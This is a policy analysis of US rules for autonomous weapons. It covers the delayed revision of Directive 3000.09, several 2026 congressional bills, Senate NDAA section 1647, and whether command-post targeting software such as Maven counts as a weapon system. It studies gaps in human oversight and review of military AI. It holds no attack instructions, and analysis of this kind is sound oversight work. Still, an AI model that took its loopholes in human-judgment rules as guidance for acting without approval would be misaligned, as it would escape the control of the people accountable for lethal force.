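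NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days. The annex could contain some of the important rules for autonomous weapons, so the public might see a new directive without seeing everything that governs its use.

Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can compare its definitions, exemptions, waivers or testing rules with those of 2023. The White House memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Because of the delay, the 2023 directive and its safeguards remain in force, and Ernst's complaint is still unresolved more than six months after Michael agreed with it.

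The Pentagon has been more definite about the organization that will use the weapons. The team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command issued a one-page memo of deadlines on 30 November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by 31 December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent mentions no date for the directive. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation in time, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

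## The case for putting the rules into law

The 2023 directive remains in force mostly because the Pentagon has been slow to replace it. Hegseth could sign a new version that omits senior review at any time, or keep the text and let his deputy waive the review for particular weapons. Supporters of a statute don't want the rules to depend so heavily on who runs the department. If Congress wrote a minimum into law, a secretary could add stricter rules but couldn't go below it without another vote in Congress.

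This argument can appeal even to people who like the directive. Michael Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law that puts people at the center of decisions to use force. In July, Representatives Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, proposed a House bill that would legally require human oversight, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A coalition of faith leaders had asked Congress in April for a law requiring meaningful human control.

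### Objections to a statute

A statute is slower to change than a directive, which needs only one signature. Senator Rounds expects any policy on AI to be outdated within six months, and he added that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries bring to the battlefield. But Congress can amend the law in every NDAA, and it used the last three to add or adjust reporting rules on autonomous weapons. The department has revised the directive's substance once since 2012. So the law has recently changed more often than the directive, although reporting rules are much easier to agree on than limits on weapons.

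A statute may also lock in a bad definition, which lawyers would have to apply until Congress fixed it. Congress could avoid this by legislating only the parts that are likely to last, which would exclude detailed test methods. The directive's distinction between targets chosen by people and targets chosen by software has survived since 2012, so it is a reasonable candidate for a statute.

Urgent needs are harder to accommodate in law. If an enemy learned to jam every American drone in a region and engineers could deliver an autonomous mode in three weeks, troops under a strict statute might have to wait for approvals while the enemy attacked them. A waiver would solve most of this problem, but Congress would have to decide who could grant one, for how long, and on what evidence.

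### Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, two months before the hearing. It would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI:

- to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", or solely because of activities that the Constitution or US law protects;
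- to employ lethal force through autonomous weapon systems "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The weapons provision adds "and supervision" to the directive's standard, but defines neither judgment nor supervision. Senator Slotkin's office described the bill as ensuring that humans authorize "when and how" lethal autonomous weapons fire, but the text is weaker than that. If a commander sent a drone to search a forest for rocket launchers, the department could argue that occasional checks on its video feed were appropriate supervision, even if nobody approved the individual attacks.

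The bill would require all other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023". If Congress had enacted it before NSPM-11, Hegseth could still have issued a new directive, but weapons that use AI would have had to comply with the old one too. This would have protected all of the old directive's safeguards at once, but it would also have preserved its flawed, overlapping definitions.

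Slotkin's waiver is much narrower than the directive's. Only the secretary could grant it, for one system at a time and for no more than a year before renewal. The secretary would have to certify in writing that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver. The secretary would also have to certify in writing that the system is no more likely to do something its commander didn't intend than trained people are to make an error in the same job under equivalent conditions. Congress would have to receive notice within five days, compared with 30 days under current law.

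Comparing the drone with human operators would require a lot of testing. If trained operators misidentify 4 vehicles in 100, about 75 independent trials without an error would give testers 95% confidence that the drone's error rate is lower. If operators misidentify one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials. The bill doesn't set a confidence level, and there may be no record of the human error rate for a new kind of mission. Even if the error rates are equal, the dangers can differ, because a thousand drones running the same recognition model can all make the same mistake on the same day.

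### What Kelly, Coons and Reed added

Senator Kelly worked with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, on a bill about design, testing and training. Kelly introduced the Senate version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June.

The bill's biggest addition is an independent check by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would have to certify any autonomous weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision before the department could field it. The directive doesn't give the director that power. The director's review would include a "red-team" assessment, in which independent testers try to defeat the weapon with jamming, false signals and other manipulation. The department would also have to retest the weapon after any "significant" software update. The bill doesn't define "significant," so it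 is unclear how often the department would have to retest a drone whose maker changes its code every few weeks.

Kelly's bill would also create a repository for reports of accidents and near misses and an office to prevent and respond to civilian harm, one of the subjects of Gallego's letter. The bill would not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

Senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrats on defense appropriations and armed services, introduced the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act on 8 June. The bill combines limits on military AI with a legal duty to maximize its use. Its one-page summary, the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), also describes two levels of risk with different oversight and reports to Congress through 2037. Operators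 would keep a manual override until AI systems became about as reliable as crewed ones, but the summary doesn't explain how to measure that reliability.

The Coons-Reed bill may also have given Congress the strongest role. Before using a weapon that no person continuously monitors, the secretary would have to find it safer than approved alternatives, notify the defense committees and allow 30 days for objections, according to PolicyRisk's *S4707* (2026).

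Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, wanted to ban the development of offensive fully autonomous weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026). The Slotkin, Kelly and Coons-Reed bills instead permit such weapons under conditions.

### The text the committee adopted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft NDAA on 10 June, two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. Members debated the draft in closed session and approved it 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) contains the main provisions on autonomous weapons, and section 1653 sets requirements for human oversight of the use of force.

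The committee's language largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill, the Arms Control Association reported. The Republican majority accepted that language in the base text, the draft that members then amend. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reported that Slotkin had said the week before that limits on AI would not have reached the base text if they were controversial. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported that Kelly nevertheless voted against the whole defense bill, objecting to its cost and to what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency.

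Section 1647 opens by making it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. The directive sets rules for how the department builds autonomous weapons but doesn't require it to build more. A future secretary who wanted fewer could therefore be in conflict with a law that many of its supporters regard as guardrails.

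| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Section 1647 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs must allow "appropriate levels" | Personnel must also exercise it | Copied and extended; "appropriate" undefined |
| Ultimate human responsibility | No such term | Design and use must make it possible | New |
| Supervision | Required for weapons in the supervised category | Required where the design makes it "appropriate" | Wider, but vague |
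| Means to stop an attack | Guaranteed for supervised weapons | At all stages, where "appropriate" | Wider, but vague |
| Fail-safes | Design must minimize failures and their consequences | Manual control under jamming or attack, where "appropriate" | New |
| Target-selection records | Technology and data must be auditable | Enough detail to review each attack | New |
| Review | Three officials approve, twice | One official verifies, twice, after consulting another | Checklist mostly copied; approvers changed |
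| Testing | Realistic tests; the testing director oversees only some programs | Similar tests; the director is responsible for every covered system | Mostly copied; oversight wider |
| Incident repository | None | Covers failures and near misses | New |
| Nuclear launch decisions | No ban | AI may not make them | New |

### Judgment and responsibility

The directive requires designs that make human judgment possible. Section 1647 would impose a stronger duty, at least on paper, by requiring the secretary to ensure that personnel actually exercise that judgment and "consistently monitor" AI-enabled autonomous weapons after deployment.

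The section's definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets out levels of risk, without specifying how much judgment each level requires. A weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. For weapons, the main practical difference is that Level 2 gets the full set of tests, while Level 1 gets only the relevant ones. Almost every weapon under the section would be Level 2, because it covers only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting.

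"Ultimate human responsibility" is also defined, as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, to supervise or stop it when the design makes that appropriate, and to ensure that its use is legal. The definition covers what a person can do before and during an attack. It doesn't identify who would be accountable if the weapon killed the wrong people, although most people would take "responsibility" to mean that somebody answers for the result.

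O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's amendment would effectively override the update that NSPM-11 ordered, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That is partly right, because a new directive couldn't cancel a duty set by law. But section 1647 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the department could comply with it and still send out drones that choose their own targets.

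### Stopping a weapon and reconstructing an attack

Kelly's design requirements survived mostly intact, including their loopholes. A weapon must let operators supervise it and intervene or end an attack, and it must have fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it. Each requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design".

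Section 1647 seems to give designers several choices for a cheap drone that will face heavy jamming. They could connect it to the operator by fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block, program it to abandon the attack if it loses contact, or decide that a manual backup isn't appropriate for an expendable munition. But the section also imposes a separate duty to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons, with no exception for jamming. Read literally, that duty would rule out many of the missions where autonomy is most useful, so the department would probably interpret it more loosely.

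The weapon must also show operators its status and "decision logic", and someone must keep records of its target-selection data, its logic and the operator's actions. If a drone hit a logging truck instead of a rocket launcher, investigators could use these records to see which image the software had examined, what confidence score it had produced and who had approved the mission. But an attack drone usually destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the most important records before impact, and jamming could block the transmission. Even a complete log might not explain why a neural network mistook the truck for a launcher.

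The training rules would help with the same kind of failure. Operators would have to take regular tests on identifying targets manually, and the department would have to let them report unreliable weapons without fear of reprisal.

### A review with fewer signatures

The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the bill as writing the Pentagon's review process into law. Section 1647 copies most of the directive's checklist but changes who applies it. The copied items include legal review, risks to non-targets, protection against tampering, and limits on the time and area of an attack.

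The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Section 1647 would require only one official to verify the weapon, either the under secretary for research and engineering or "a designee of the Secretary," in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy would have no required role. The text doesn't require the designee to be senior or independent of the program, so Hegseth could apparently choose DAWG's director to review DAWG's weapons. The Pentagon could keep all three signatures as its own stricter rule, but it could also cut them and point out that Congress required only one.

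Other parts of the proposed review are tougher than the directive. The review would be required before prototyping as well as before formal development, whereas the directive doesn't require approval to build a prototype. Verification would expire after three years, though a "substantially similar variant" would share the original weapon's approval. The text doesn't define substantial similarity, an important omission for drones that change often.

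Under the directive, the testing director approves plans only for major programs and a few others. Section 1647 would close this gap by making the director or a designee responsible for tests of every covered weapon, including cheap drones. The Arms Control Association noted, however, that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. Many of the other provisions are close to the directive's, including the rule about retesting when a weapon's state transition matrix changes.

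### Incidents and nuclear weapons

The incident repository, which comes from Kelly's bill, is probably the most useful new provision. The department would have to collect reports of malfunctions, unexpected behavior and near misses, in a system modeled on those used for aviation safety. If the software chose a target against the commander's intent, a report would be required even if a person stopped the attack. Ernst could not give a public example of the directive failing, and a repository might show whether such failures exist. But section 1647 omits Kelly's requirement for a classified briefing on the repository at least every six months, and requires only a general annual report on how the department is carrying out the section.

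The nuclear provision prohibits using AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike Gillibrand's bill, it does not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets. Software could also still warn a president that missiles were approaching. If the president ordered a launch after a false warning, the provision probably wouldn't apply, because a person would have made the decision.

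### Exceptions that could defeat the rule

The directive lists what it doesn't cover, such as mines, and separately lists autonomous weapons that need no senior review but must still meet its design and testing rules. Section 1647 merges much of the two lists. As a result, supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment, such as missiles or drones, as targets would be exempt from the section's human-judgment duties, review and testing rules. These weapons would still be subject to the general ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and to the directive's rules for as long as the department kept them.

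The definition of an autonomous weapon has a more worrying gap, because it leaves out a weapon whose only autonomy is "terminal guidance" towards a "target class" that an operator designated before or at launch. "Rocket launchers" could be a target class. Under the directive, an operator who names only a type of vehicle hasn't selected a specific target group, but under section 1647, the maker of a drone that searches for launchers could argue that the drone isn't autonomous. Terminal guidance normally means guidance in the last part of a flight, so a long search probably wouldn't qualify, but the text doesn't define the term. Another exception in the section is much narrower and covers only a target that an operator "individually designated". If Congress enacted both passages, the department would have to work out how they fit together.

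The committee gave the department wide latitude to meet urgent needs. Instead of a waiver procedure like Slotkin's, Section 1647 has a clause stating that nothing in the section should be read as preventing the rapid development and deployment of military AI in "a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The section doesn't define a crisis, require anyone to declare one or set a time limit. The department could have invoked this clause throughout the fighting with Iran.

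The section is also meant to be temporary, lasting until the technology matures, but it gives no end date or test of maturity. It contains no penalty for breaking its rules. Elsewhere in the bill, the committee limited travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. War on the Rocks noted that the Senate bill contains many travel restrictions that last until officials meet set objectives. The committee did not use this method to enforce section 1647, though it could have.

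One critic, González, told Responsible Statecraft that it was misleading to suggest the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The criticism is right about section 1647, which prohibits a few uses and encourages most others.

### Ernst's concerns

Section 1647 most directly addresses Ernst's worry about joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions by covering both lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps to validate or acquire a target, decide on an attack or calculate how to carry it out. However, one of its exceptions is for systems "that are not weapon systems", and a contractor might try to claim that exception for command-post software.

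The section only partly addresses Ernst's concern about pace. Reviews that expire and tests for cheap drones would help officials keep track of a growing arsenal, but the section provides no extra reviewers or testers. It also doesn't require the formal review she asked Michael about, which would examine whether governance is keeping up with DAWG's growth. The annual report could cover that question if the department or Congress wanted it to.

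The committee adopted the text three weeks after the hearing, but the effort began earlier and had another prominent cause. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was already writing a bill in March and considering adding it to the NDAA, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Coons's office connected the Coons-Reed bill to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also traced the committee's provisions to that dispute.

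### Where the bill stands

The House passed its NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The bill mandates updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. This is much weaker than a statutory minimum, because the department would still write the rules. If negotiators chose that approach over section 1647, Congress would be repeating much of what Trump had already ordered.

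The Senate hasn't voted on its version. On 14 July a motion to move towards debate got 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 senators against. On 27 July a senator made another motion to take up the bill, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), but the Senate had still not done so by 17 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise by then. Its list of unresolved differences includes the Senate's proposed robotics command but not section 1647. That could mean the section is less contentious, or that the newsletter's main readers, defense contractors, care more about other provisions.

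No compromise text seems to have appeared by early December, and the White House seems not to have published any objection to section 1647. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust rules in the final act.

If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and Democrats will control the next attempt. Reed, who helped write much of section 1647, is in line to chair the Senate committee, and Slotkin is in line to take over the subcommittee from Ernst, who is leaving the Senate. They could restore stronger provisions from the earlier bills, such as Kelly's independent certification. Democrats therefore have some reason to wait, but waiting would leave Hegseth in sole control of the directive for longer.

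Democrats' majorities wouldn't be enough to override a veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member is present. By 12 November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats, and they and their independent allies held at least 55 Senate seats. If the rules miss this year's NDAA, they may not become law until the end of 2027, because the next bill will start with the president's budget request, due in early February, and Congress usually finishes the NDAA in December.

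## Whether the directive covers AI software that picks targets

Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, and a targeting program running in a command post is not itself a munition. Whether the directive covers the program depends on how it works, how its output reaches a munition, and who chooses the target. Ernst's complaint was about combining such software with munitions. The Pentagon or Congress, whichever writes the next rules, will have to decide whether they apply only to munitions or also to the software that proposes targets for them.

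### How Maven turns sensor data into a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its troops, when its drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir soon replaced it. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, usually called Maven. The individual steps it carries out are fairly ordinary, although a Pentagon official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) described it as "magically" turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow.

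Maven starts by collecting data. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target, which an analyst can then confirm or reject. Maven also compares the sensor data with other records, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases, according to Defense One (2026). This matters most for buildings, which can look much the same from above regardless of who is inside.

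A user can ask Maven for ways to attack one of these targets. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft and other weapons nearby, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Large language models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

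Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists relaying strike orders among Maven's functions. In an example a Palantir representative gave Janes, Palantir's platform, the software on which Maven runs, would send a message over the military data network Link 16 to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot would only need to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. For an attack drone, the equivalent message would contain coordinates and perhaps a picture of the target.

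In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal program in the Pentagon's budget.

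### One launcher, forty launchers and a valley

Suppose an officer is using software like this to find mobile rocket launchers and has attack drones available. In version A, the software proposes one launcher, the officer examines the entry and approves it, and a drone flies to the coordinates. In version B, the software ranks the launchers it has found and shows the officer the top 40, and the officer approves them all with one click. In version C, the officer approves attacks on any rocket launcher in a certain valley for the next two hours, and the drones search the valley and choose which launchers to attack.

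| Version | What the officer approves | What picks the individual launchers | Category of the drone | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One launcher | The officer, from the software's proposal | Semi-autonomous | No |
| B | A list of 40 launchers | The officer formally, though software compiled the list | Semi-autonomous, if the drones attack only listed launchers | No |
| C | An area and a type of target | The drone | Autonomous | Yes |

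The entries for A and B assume that nobody intends the drone to have an autonomous mode as well, because a drone with both modes normally needs senior review.

Version A is the easiest to classify because the Department of Defense explicitly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use software for "cuing potential targets to operators". But the directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". If Maven isn't a weapon system, the officer at its screen may not be an operator, and the crew that launches the drone only received the coordinates. On a very literal reading, no operator selected the launcher. The department is unlikely to read its own rule that way, but the definition seems to have been written with a person at the weapon's controls in mind, rather than one in a headquarters.

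The batch of 40 launchers is harder to classify. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The officer may have selected 40 individual targets very quickly, or the software may have selected them and the officer merely authorized the result. The department would probably conclude that the officer selected them, because a weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over "the decision to select". An officer who can remove a launcher from the list has that control, even without ever using it.

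The directive also allows software to do "prioritizing selected targets", which means ranking targets that an operator has already chosen. In version B, the software ranks the launchers before the officer chooses, and the ranking determines which ones the officer sees. The directive's list of permitted functions is open-ended, so it probably also covers ranking potential targets, though it doesn't name that function.

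Calling the batch a "specific target group" doesn't help much. Forty launchers scattered across a province are a discrete group in the sense that they can be counted, but they share only a type and a high ranking, so they have little in common with the "particular formation of enemy tanks" in the directive's examples. The tanks in Tan's example at least started out as a formation.

Version B would be even harder to classify if the launcher ranked 17th drove away before its drone arrived and the software redirected the drone to the launcher ranked 41st, which the officer never approved. The drone could no longer count as a weapon that attacks only what an operator selected, but the software that made the new choice isn't on the drone.

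In version C the category is clear, because a type of target is not a specific target group, and none of the exemptions from senior review applies. It is still unclear how large a single target can be.

In a Russian strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, operators directed a drone to a gas station, and its software then picked out what investigators believe were propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation described in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* The strike killed three civilians. Under the American definitions, the drone was autonomous if the tanks were the target. If the target was the gas station, the operators had selected it and the software only chose where to hit it, which would arguably make the drone semi-autonomous.

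### Moving the choice to the command post

In version C, each drone carries the software that chooses targets. Suppose instead that the drones can only fly to coordinates, and that software in the command post finds launchers in the valley and sends a drone to each one without further human approval. The officer has approved the same thing as before, and the drones destroy the same launchers.

The drones are much harder to classify, though. They aren't semi-autonomous, because no operator selected their targets, and they don't seem autonomous either, because they can't select targets themselves. The software can, but the directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

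The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary's long-standing definition is broad, covering one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people required for self-sufficiency. Drones that can't find a target without the command-post software aren't self-sufficient, so lawyers could treat the software as part of the weapon system. But a program like Maven serves many kinds of weapons, most of which can also attack coordinates that a person types in, so lawyers could just as reasonably conclude that those weapons are complete without it. The department doesn't appear to have published its interpretation.

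NOTUS reported in June that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or set specific testing protocols for it. The directive's testing rules do cover AI on a munition, so the report is wrong on that point, but it may well be right about AI in a command post.

### Bondar and Mande's definition

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to settle the question by redefining "autonomous weapon system". They point out that the directive's test concerns a person's role in targeting, whatever the system is made of, so its logic should extend to software. But they think people still apply the category to the drone or missile rather than the software. Their definition would cover "any agent", whether in a munition or in the software commanding it, that "is capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". The software that sends drones into the valley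 would qualify.

Bondar and Mande's main evidence comes from Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drones and coordinates them with a battle management system called Delta. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, so they argue that the software connecting the drones has gone from a supporting tool to the warfighting system.

That is good evidence that the software is important, but not that it already chooses targets alone. They say a typical strike with one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They expect software that selects and engages targets without an operator "soon". Maven is the American system closest to what they describe, but they say it was built for intelligence and targeting and can't direct thousands of drones in real time, so it doesn't yet do what worries them.

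The senators find support in NSPM-11, which treats AI as a layered "technology stack" and requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, including those that run only on servers. This is a fair reading of the memorandum's general approach, but its one sentence on Directive 3000.09 doesn't call for a new definition.

Bondar and Mande want DAWG to lead the work on software that can direct any drone, and they want the services to start experimenting with autonomy now. But they don't explain how senior review would work for such a program. If engineers update the software every week, the rule requiring a new review after substantial changes could delay the system they want, unless officials wrote the original approval very broadly.

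### How wide the scope would become

An obvious objection is that the definition would cover far too much. Bondar and Mande themselves say that the directive would then apply to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that schedules fuel trucks can lead to a kill if the fuel goes to a bomber. Three senior officials could not review every such program, and trying to do so would not make anyone safer.

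The definition is much narrower than that summary. It covers only agents that both select and engage targets without further human intervention. That excludes the fuel program, and it excludes Maven if a user orders each strike. It also excludes the software in versions A and B, because an officer approves the targets before anything launches.

The word "capable" could bring some of this software back under the directive. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a person remains in the loop but that a military can adapt the system, within legal bounds, to the extent that it "wants to automate targeting". If Maven had a setting that let it order strikes by itself, the whole platform might count as an autonomous weapon system, even if every command kept the setting off. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, and among other things the platform processes requests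 to share intelligence with allies. To make any review manageable, the department would first need to separate the part that orders strikes from the rest.

Bondar and Mande would also need to define "engage", which the directive doesn't. If only the munition counts as engaging a target, even their wording doesn't cover software that sends launch orders.

S. 4697, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a flawed definition. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a missile that only recognizes a tank and shows it to a gunner could count as autonomous. Read literally, the bill could therefore regulate many ordinary guided missiles, but it might not cover targeting software such as Maven, because the definition is limited to weapon systems.

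### Software that only advises

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object more fundamentally that tools for recommending targets aren't weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly says that AI used only for navigation or intelligence analysis doesn't necessarily make a weapon autonomous. A Pentagon official said in June that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV.

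This objection is convincing for version A. The officer examines one proposal and can reject it, as officers have always done with proposals from human analysts. Calling the software an autonomous weapon would erase the distinction between advising and choosing, which is the most useful part of the directive. For the batch of 40, the objection is convincing only to the extent that the officer examines the batch attentively, which no definition can guarantee.

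The objection also describes current practice, which the department expects to change. Its revised targeting doctrine contrasts today's systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A weapon that worked this way would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless exempt. If command-post software worked this way and gave the orders to ordinary missiles, officials could argue that no autonomous weapon was involved. As the Pentagon carries out this doctrine, it will be less able to rely on the claim that its software only advises.

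### What the other rules require

Even if Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to Maven, the software's users must still follow the law of war, which covers every attack, however the attacker found the target. Commanders have to direct attacks at military targets, take feasible precautions to verify them, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

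These duties fall on people and don't limit software's error rate or require anyone to retest it after an update. The law mostly judges commanders on the information they had at the time. A commander who reasonably relied on a bad target list might have done nothing illegal, and the software could keep producing bad lists.

The department's lawyers review new weapons before troops get them, but this review, like the directive, is limited to weapons. Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone systems exempts systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That exemption makes sense for a microphone that listens for drones. The memo doesn't cover Maven, but if lawyers treated target-recognition software as another sensor, it could also avoid extensive review.

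Targeting doctrine is more directly relevant because it sets out official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. The unpublished April revision added a chapter on AI and new material on reducing civilian harm. It also calls for ethical guidelines but still does not include them.

Targeting errors can occur before any munition is involved. Early in the war with Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. NOTUS reported that the school was on record as a military facility, apparently because of outdated data. Public reports don't establish that AI software proposed the school as a target, so it would be wrong to blame Maven. But a missile that passes every test in the directive can still hit the wrong building if the target was chosen in error. The law of war and targeting doctrine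 applied to this strike but didn't prevent it.

The Pentagon's AI policy comes closest to regulating the software itself. Its five ethical principles apply to AI in a command post as well as on a drone. They require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and call for testing throughout its life. Following these principles strictly would close much of the gap.

The principles are hard to enforce. They don't require three senior officials to approve a targeting program before anyone uses it. KJZZ reported that the more detailed tenets in the 2021 memo are weaker still because they aren't a department instruction. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council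 coordinating the work had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

There is also a conflict of interest. In March, Feinberg ordered oversight of Maven moved to the chief digital and AI office, which also contained the understaffed division responsible for these tenets. More recently, a Pentagon release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026) listed Maven among the programs supported by a Super Intelligence Office, whose mission is to put such tools in soldiers' hands "at speed and scale". An office with that mission isn't the ideal judge of whether a targeting program needs more testing.

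### How far the gap extends

Ernst's premise is weakest for AI on the munition itself, because the directive already covers a drone that chooses its own targets. Connecting the drone to Maven doesn't exempt it from senior review. An article published by the National Defense University describes the directive as necessary but too narrow for AI across command, surveillance and weapons. That criticism applies much more to command software than to drones.

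The directive's clearest gap concerns command-post software that chooses targets and orders attacks without a person approving each one. Officials could read the directive as covering the software together with the drones it commands, but they could also review a simple drone by itself, find no autonomy in it, and decide that the software is not a weapon. There is no public evidence that the United States has fielded such a combination, so the department still has time to fix the wording. It might be enough to add one sentence defining software that selects targets and orders attacks as part of any weapon system it commands. This would cover the case that Bondar and Mande worry about without covering the fuel trucks.

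That sentence would have little effect on software that proposes targets for a person to approve, which American forces already use on a very large scale. Even if the department declared Maven a weapon system, the approvals in versions A and B would still make it semi-autonomous, so it would not need senior review. It would, however, have to meet the directive's testing and monitoring requirements.

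Those duties would be worth having. If the software's labels are right 95 percent of the time, a batch of 40 launchers will contain two mistakes on average, and testing the drones won't reveal them. The department could require the same tests for targeting software through its AI policy, without classifying the software as a weapon or requiring three senior officials to approve it.

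## Whether reviews and testing can keep up with the number of new weapons

Testing command-post software as well as munitions would add work for a Pentagon testing office that has lost about half its civilian posts since May 2025. Ernst's evidence about pace included DAWG's $55 billion request, but by early December 2026 Congress seemed unlikely to provide more than a small part of it. The likely shortfall weakens her evidence more than her conclusion, because the amount of reviewing and testing depends mostly on the number of designs and how often their software changes.

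### What Congress did with the $55 billion

Only about $1 billion of DAWG's request was in the regular defense budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill for defense, which senior Republicans opposed early on. In June, Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said a new reconciliation bill with defense money was "not an option", and Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, agreed, according to Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion that month but called it "risky and uncoordinated" to fund major purchases through a separate bill.

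The House later passed a budget resolution, the step before a reconciliation bill, with room for only $60 billion of defense spending, most of it for replacing munitions and paying for current conflicts. The Senate had stalled by 14 October, when Hegseth told an Army conference that he wanted roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). This is almost certainly the same money as the $53.6 billion, although some coverage treated it as an additional request. MeriTalk places Hegseth's figure inside the $350 billion bill, and Legal 500 places the $53.6 billion there too.

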